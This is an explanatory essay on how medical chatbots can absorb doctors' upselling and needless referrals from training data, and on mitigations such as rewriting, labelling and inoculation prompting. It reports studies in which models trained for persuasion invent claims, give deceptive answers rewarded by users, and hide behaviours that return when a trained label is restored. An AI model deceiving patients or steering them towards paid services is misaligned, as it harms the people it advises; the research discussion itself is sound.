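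A later experiment found that dishonest persuasion can spread to new subjects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the rise in that probability over three messages, whether or not the prosecutor kept to the evidence.

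Against a juror who was hard to persuade, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. They also invented more when playing a house seller or a nutritionist, although they had trained only on trials. The nutritionist, who had to persuade a patient to follow advice on energy levels, is the role closest to a platform doctor. But the model was instructed to persuade in every role. The dishonesty therefore carried over from one persuasive task to another, but this doesn't show that the models would try to sell to anyone who asks for advice.

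Some of the invented claims may also have been mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. Wei and colleagues took false claims that the models had made up and asked the models, outside the trial, whether each was true. Models from later in training were more likely to accept the same claims. An increase in false statements therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned to deceive.

Patients' ratings could have a similar effect on a model. Hu and colleagues simulated therapy conversations and fine-tuned a Llama model on those that the simulated users rated highest. Some users had biased or harmful wishes, such as a recovering alcoholic who wanted to start drinking again. With no such users, the trained model gave deceptive answers to 27.9% of test questions. The rate was 30.5% when they made up a tenth of users and 36.5% when they made up all of them. The first increase is too small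 to mean much, but the overall trend fits the concern that patients sometimes reward bad advice.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on benign arguments for various claims. Afterwards, the model more often tried to persuade people of things without being asked, including harmful claims. This is some of the best evidence that training a model to imitate text can give it a broader tendency. However, each training example was an argument from start to finish, whereas a doctor's sales pitch may be one sentence at the end of a sound answer.

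Later training may affect a model's recommendations more than imitation does. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed three open models through their training stages and measured how often they chose a commonly recommended brand over the best-known one, such as Brooks over Nike for running shoes. The imitation stage raised or lowered this rate by at most 6 percentage points. The next stage, in which the models learned from pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised it by 11 to 24 points.

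The pairs contained almost no brands. In one model's 260,000 pairs, the better answer named the commonly recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of whichever model had judged the answers. In the one case with a single judge, GPT-4o, the trained model's choices moved 8 points towards GPT-4o's own preferences.

If a judge's preferences can spread this way, a medical model could pick up a bias from how its answers are scored as well as from the answers it copies. HuatuoGPT's second stage rewarded answers that resembled a doctor's reply, so it might have spread the doctors' preferences further than the first stage did. This is speculative, because Parikh studied brands and the three models came from one laboratory.

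### Changing the demonstrators' pay

The most direct test would be to pay demonstrators in different ways and compare the models trained on their answers. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study. The searches did not cover medical journals or the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere.

The closest experiment, in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), studied people who label images. Some workers received £4.50, and others could earn a further £3 for accuracy. Workers with clear rules and the bonus did best but took the longest. The paper reports on the labels but not on any model trained with them.

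Developers have noticed that pay affects their data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two groups of workers who talked to a chatbot and compared its answers. One group, which usually supplied 80% to 85% of the comparisons, was paid per task, which according to the paper encouraged quicker conversations. Training a separate model on each group's data would have come close to the missing experiment, although these workers chose between answers rather than writing them.

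Economic theory has so far focused on effort. Both *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treat the developer as an employer who cannot see how carefully people work and must design their pay accordingly. But a doctor who earns a bonus for follow-up consultations may work carefully and still recommend too many.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign doctors to a salary, a fee per answer or a bonus per follow-up, and give them all the same patients' questions. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of one model on each group's answers and ask each copy about skin conditions, surgery and laptops. Having a language model write the slanted answers would be much cheaper, but if Vetter and colleagues are right about human-written text, the slant could then spread further than it would from real doctors' answers.

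## Can the platform's influence be removed from the training data?

A developer can remove greetings and sales lines from doctors' answers with a short instruction to a language model. Recommendations for drugs or tests that a doctor chose for the wrong reason are much harder to remove, because they read like any other medical advice.

Take an invented answer to a patient who has had an itchy rash for two days:

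> Hello, and thank you for using our service. You have hives. Take Zyrtec once a day for a week. You should also see a dermatologist for allergy tests. For more help, book a follow-up consultation with me.

Zyrtec is a brand of cetirizine, an antihistamine. If an unbranded version would work just as well for less money and the patient does not need the tests, only the diagnosis and the type of drug are worth copying. The brand, the referral and the sales line are not, though only the sales line looks out of place.

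### Cleaning up the text

Meerkat, a family of medical models from a team led from Korea University, was trained partly on a cleaned version of the ChatDoctor data. In *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to edit 112,165 answers from doctors, which made up about a quarter of Meerkat's training examples. They asked it to remove people's names, mentions of particular platforms and scraping artifacts, and to make each answer sound like a practising health professional. They also objected to phrases such as "thank you for your query", which they thought belonged on a website rather than in a consultation. They did not mention sales pitches, brands or referrals.

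After this treatment, the sample answer might read:

> I understand your concern about the rash. You have hives. Take Zyrtec once a day for a week. You should also see a dermatologist for allergy tests. If you need more help, feel free to ask.

The sales line has become a general offer of help, which is harmless from a free chatbot. GPT-3.5 would probably keep an ending like this, because two of the three edited answers it received as examples invite further questions. The answer still includes the brand and the unnecessary tests.

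Light editing can also change the medical advice. In one of the three examples, a doctor suspects that a baby has a lung infection, tells the parent to see a doctor, and recommends a chest X-ray to rule out pneumonia. The researchers' manually edited version still tells the parent to see a doctor, but says the doctor "may suggest a chest X-ray". That change is reasonable for a chatbot, which cannot order an X-ray. But GPT-3.5 was given this example for every answer it edited, so it may have made other doctors' recommendations less definite too. The edited data would then contain more of the vagueness that critics call defensive advice.

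Cleaning cannot restore advice already missing from the data. Where an earlier program had replaced "drops" and the rest of the sentence with "ChatDoctor", GPT-3.5 could delete the name or guess the missing word, but could not recover what the doctor wrote next. Deleting the broken words also removes the marker needed to trace what a model copied from these answers.

To test Meerkat's advice, Kim and colleagues used K-QA, a set of 201 everyday clinical questions. Health professionals had answered each question and listed the statements that a good answer must include. GPT-4 then checked each model's answer against the list:

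completeness = required statements the answer covers ÷ all required statements

A second score, factuality, is the share of answers that contradict none of the professionals' statements.

| | Completeness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | 63.0% | 89.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, a general model of similar size | 62.4% | 88.1% |
| Meerkat-7B | 70.3% | 89.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 92.5% |

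Meerkat covered more than ChatDoctor did, but cleaning the answers may have contributed little to the difference. Meerkat started from a newer model and was also trained on 78,000 questions and worked answers based on medical textbooks. Kim and colleagues did not train a version on the uncleaned answers for comparison.

Neither score can detect upselling. If a model added "book a follow-up consultation with me" to a good answer, the answer would still cover the required statements and contradict none of them. A needless referral would usually go undetected too. The paper reports no separate test for either.

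In its printed examples, neither the professionals nor ChatDoctor referred the user to a health professional for three questions, about an antibiotic, a sexually transmitted infection and a weight-loss drug. GPT-4 did so for all three and Meerkat for two. ChatDoctor's answers were otherwise worse, with wrong information about both drugs. Three questions are too few to prove much, but Meerkat may have copied the caution of OpenAI's models, since it was trained on a good deal of their text.

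### Rewriting the whole answer

A developer can instead keep the doctor's medical decisions and replace nearly all of the wording. *DISC-MedLLM* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 420,000 Chinese consultations, 400,000 of them from MedDialog. GPT-3.5 had to keep the key information in each doctor's reply, explain it more fully, and adopt a gentler tone. It also had to change or remove anything an AI could not do, such as looking at a scan or asking the patient to register for an appointment.

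The detailed instructions go further than Meerkat's. They rule out advice about particular hospitals or doctors, and they tell GPT-3.5 to check its work again for any remaining bookings. Bao and colleagues wanted replies that suited an AI assistant and do not present these rules as a defence against selling, but the rules would remove much of the most direct upselling. The sample answer might become:

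> I'm sorry to hear about your rash. From your description, it is probably hives, which are itchy, raised patches on the skin. Zyrtec blocks histamine, which causes the itching, so please take it once a day for a week. A dermatologist can also arrange allergy tests, which may help find the cause.

Rewriting a doctor's answer can make a biased recommendation more persuasive. Here, GPT-3.5 removed the sales line but kept the unnecessary tests and added a medical reason for them. The doctor may have recommended the tests for money or self-protection, but a model trained on the rewritten answer would learn the added reason.

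The choice stays in the data because it is part of the key information that GPT-3.5 must keep. Bao and colleagues sensibly made this rule because language models invent medical facts, and they wanted GPT-3.5 to rephrase the doctors' knowledge without adding its own. But the rule preserves biased prescriptions as well as sound ones. In the Haodf consultation about a child's swelling, the rules would remove the invitation to the doctor's own hospital but keep the second scan, whether or not the child needed it.

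Brand names are easier to remove than recommendations for unnecessary tests, since a program with a list of drugs could change "Zyrtec" to "cetirizine" in every answer. To remove such a recommendation, the rewriting model would have to judge what the patient needed. A developer who trusted it to do that would have much less reason to train on doctors' answers.

Bao and colleagues tested the trained model in 73 simulated consultations based on real cases. GPT-3.5 played the patient for three rounds, and GPT-4 scored the conversations on a scale of 1 to 5.

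| | Asking for information | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-MedLLM | 4.64 | 4.47 | 4.66 |
| HuatuoGPT | 4.40 | 4.62 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.30 | 4.53 | 4.55 |

DISC-MedLLM was the best of the four at asking for information but the least accurate. That fits the idea that a model trained on consultations learns to question patients better than it learns to give good all-round advice. GPT-4 judged its own answers along with the others, so its high marks may be inflated.

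None of the marks measured sales pitches or needless referrals. Counting referrals would not have been enough to find the needless ones, because someone would have to judge each referral against the patient's condition. In one printed conversation, for example, DISC-MedLLM recommends that a patient with jaundice and a suspected pancreatic tumour see a doctor promptly for more tests. The patient had already had one of the suggested tests, but urgent care is plainly right here.

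### Labelling answers without changing them

A developer who labels the answers does not have to decide which referrals are unnecessary. The developer leaves every answer intact and adds information missing from the record, such as how the platform paid the doctor.

In the earlier invented example, a model trained on both fee-dependent and salaried doctors made a sales pitch in 44% of its answers. If each training question came with a note saying how the doctor was paid, the model could learn each group's rate separately. The operator would then add the note for salaried doctors to every user's question, and the rate would fall to 5%, the same as those doctors' own. The same note could also reduce unnecessary tests, even if nobody had identified which tests were unnecessary.

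This method works only if the two groups of doctors see similar patients. If salaried doctors treated milder illnesses, for example, the model might learn to answer as though every user had a mild illness. The method also requires records of pay, which the public datasets do not include. If all the doctors on a platform worked under the same pay rules, the data would contain no second group for the model to imitate.

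A developer without such records can try inoculation prompting, which two research teams described in papers of that name in October 2025. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training question, then leaves it out when people use the model. For the sample answer, the instruction could be "Recommend branded drugs, unnecessary tests and paid follow-ups". The doctor's answer stays the same. If the method works, the finished model diagnoses hives and recommends an antihistamine, but does not recommend a brand, unnecessary tests or a paid follow-up unless someone asks for them.

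The training penalty helps explain why this might work. Suppose a model would make a sales pitch 5% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time when told to sell. The penalty for a doctor's pitch is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, without the instruction and −log 0.90, or about 0.1, with it. The pitch is already likely under the instruction, so training should do little to make pitches more likely in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation.

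In one test of the method, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths problems, half in Spanish and half in French. It then answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the Spanish training examples only, the model reliably answered in French. A dataset in which only some doctors sell is similar, although it is far easier to tell Spanish from French than good advice from slanted advice.

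In a harder test, every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction about Spanish, the model learned to write in English and still often used capitals, but less than it would have without the instruction. A label meant to suppress one habit can therefore weaken another that appears in the same answers. This could be dangerous in a medical model, because a label about unnecessary referrals might also make the model less likely to send someone with chest pain to hospital.

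The label has to describe the specific behaviour to be removed. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated harmful answers on other subjects, but the model still wrote insecure code. Similarly, a vague label about greed might stop a medical model from favouring sellers in general but not from giving patients sales pitches.

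*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports useful results in four other settings. In one, a model was trained to score restaurant reviews on data where reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. The model did badly on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling it during training about the link between ambience and score recovered most of the lost accuracy. A friendly greeting that tends to come before a sales pitch is a similar misleading cue.

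Another of their experiments used text written by people, as doctors' answers are. They selected about 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Training on these replies with an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" produced a less abusive model. Four of the five instructions worked better than ordinary training followed by a request for respectful replies. This suggests that labelling doctors' answers during training may do more than telling the finished model not to sell.

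Choosing the instruction takes some trial and error. The more strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as a label, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 (1 is a perfect match) in four of the five cases tested. But small changes in wording mattered. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

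Most doctors' answers contain no sales pitch, so labelling every answer as containing one would often be wrong. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they labelled good data as bad, although one model became worse at following instructions. They also found early signs that the protection weakens with longer training, which could be a problem for datasets with hundreds of thousands of consultations.

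A more basic limit is that the developer must know what to label. This is easy for a sales line but harder for defensive advice, because a developer who can't measure it can't check which label produces it or whether the label has worked.

### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation prompting may hide a behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's tastes and life story, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format from the bad examples. When the researchers added the label "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, the model almost never made this claim in normal use, but it did so nearly 100% of the time when they put the label back.

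The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates. So did some harmless instructions that shared only a few words with the label. Results differed greatly between training runs, and a different label brought the behaviour back only when the new instruction was very close to it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that when the labelling took place earlier in training, negating the label often still produced the bad behaviour.

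Telling a medical chatbot "Never recommend paid consultations" could therefore backfire, because the instruction might evoke the label that the model learned to connect with selling. Searching for instructions with similar wording would not find every risk. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the label produces, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than the text alone does.

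Doctors' answers may be a difficult case because the model did not write them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a label requesting false answers. Restoring the label led to misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when another model had written the answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Having the model rewrite doctors' answers in its own words before training might help too, but self-written answers did not lower the rate in every model tested.

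Labelling also doesn't restrain an operator that wants to sell, and the operator could use the label as a sales instruction. In tests by Wichers and colleagues, two of six models became more willing after inoculation to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

A newer version of the method reduces the accidental triggers. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5% of the examples, which they knew were clean, and repeated them until they made up 25% of what the model saw in training. They paired these examples with a variety of ordinary instructions and put the label on everything else. Across six experiments, one of which used dangerous medical advice, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often under ordinary instructions than models trained with standard inoculation, and kept more of the behaviour they were supposed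 to learn.

Mistakenly putting bad examples in the clean group made the unwanted behaviour much more common, while labelling clean examples as bad did little harm. A developer can therefore leave any doubtful examples out of the clean group. Five percent of HealthCareMagic-100k would be about 5,000 answers, and the method still helped when only 1% of the examples were clean.

Reviewers could realistically check 5,000 answers for sales lines, brands and links, but defensive advice would be harder to identify. Reviewers who regard a cautious referral as normal would consistently accept such referrals, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested only random sorting mistakes, not consistent ones. They also knew which examples were clean because they had created a good and a bad answer to each question. The doctors' datasets have no such pairs.

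None of these labelling experiments tested sales pitches to patients or needless referrals. The closest was on dangerous medical advice, which is easier to recognise than an unnecessary allergy test.

### Replacing the doctors' answers

Developers can also discard the platform's answers and create new consultations from textbook cases or exam questions. The sample answer would then disappear, and the model would learn about hives from one of those consultations instead.

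*Dialogue is Better Than Monologue* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) produced 22,200 consultations this way from 10,200 exam questions and 12,000 medical articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, turned each case into a conversation in which the patient reveals information gradually and the doctor asks about the rest. Two small models then learned to produce only the doctor's side.

Liu and colleagues tested the models by giving them a patient's background, a question, the correct answer and a jumbled list of evidence. The models had to put the relevant sentences in order. On the more advanced questions, models trained on conversations put 30% of the sentences in the right place, compared with 18% for models trained on the material in its original form and 20% for models without extra training. This is weak evidence that a model would question a real patient well, because the models already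 had the diagnosis and did not need to discover anything from the patient. The test also did not cover referrals or selling.

Google trained AMIE, its research system for diagnostic conversations, partly on consultations in which language models played both doctor and patient. Its developers reported in 2024 that specialist doctors rated AMIE above primary care doctors on most measures when both held text chats with patient actors. Simulated consultations, in which no doctor is trying to earn a fee, can therefore contribute to a strong medical chatbot.

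Simulating the conversations removes the influence of the platform's pay rules but adds the biases of the model that writes them, much as ChatGPT's examples seem to have taught one version of HuatuoGPT to refer patients. Replacing every doctor with one language model also loses the variety that might let different doctors' mistakes cancel out. If that model recommends referrals too often, every set of examples it writes will contain too many.

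### What the graders reward

A developer can ask doctors to list what a good answer should contain, then score each answer against the list. HuatuoGPT's developers instead rewarded answers that resembled a doctor's reply. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses such lists to score answers in 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop it. HealthBench is a test, but developers can use similar criteria as a reward in training.

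For the sample question, a doctor might award points for recognising hives, recommending an antihistamine, and warning the patient to get emergency help if breathing becomes difficult. The original answer would miss the third point, and someone who merely copied it would not notice. The doctor could also deduct points for the allergy tests or the sales line. If the doctor did not think to add that criterion, the answer could include both without losing points.

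In OpenAI's comparison, answers that doctors wrote without AI scored well below those of the best models. This is further evidence against treating doctors' written answers as the best available examples of medical advice, but part of the gap may arise because a checklist rewards answers that cover more items. Suppose a list has five items worth one point each, and the patient needs to hear only two of them. A doctor who gives those two in a short reply scores 40%, while a chatbot that also covers two of the less important items scores 80%.

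The doctors who write the criteria earn nothing from the patient's next consultation, so they have no obvious reason to reward upselling. They may still bring the caution they learned in practice. Adding "advises the patient to see a doctor" is easy, and leaving it out may feel risky. On a platform, this caution would affect only the doctor's own answers, but a doctor who writes criteria could make defensive advice part of the score for every model that trains on them.

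Developers and their automatic judges may also favour long answers. Kim and colleagues left out the human explanations in one set of exam questions because they were too brief, and preferred GPT-4's explanations to human experts' because GPT-4's were more detailed. Bao and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length when it marked consultations, but did not report whether this worked. They could have checked by adding harmless padding to some answers and having GPT-4 mark them again.

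HealthBench is better suited than K-QA to catching needless alarm or padding, since its themes include emergency referrals and how much detail a response should give. It does not measure whether a model steers patients towards paid services. To measure that, developers would need to use conversations in which the patient can safely stay at home, and deduct points for any unnecessary visit, test or product the model recommends.
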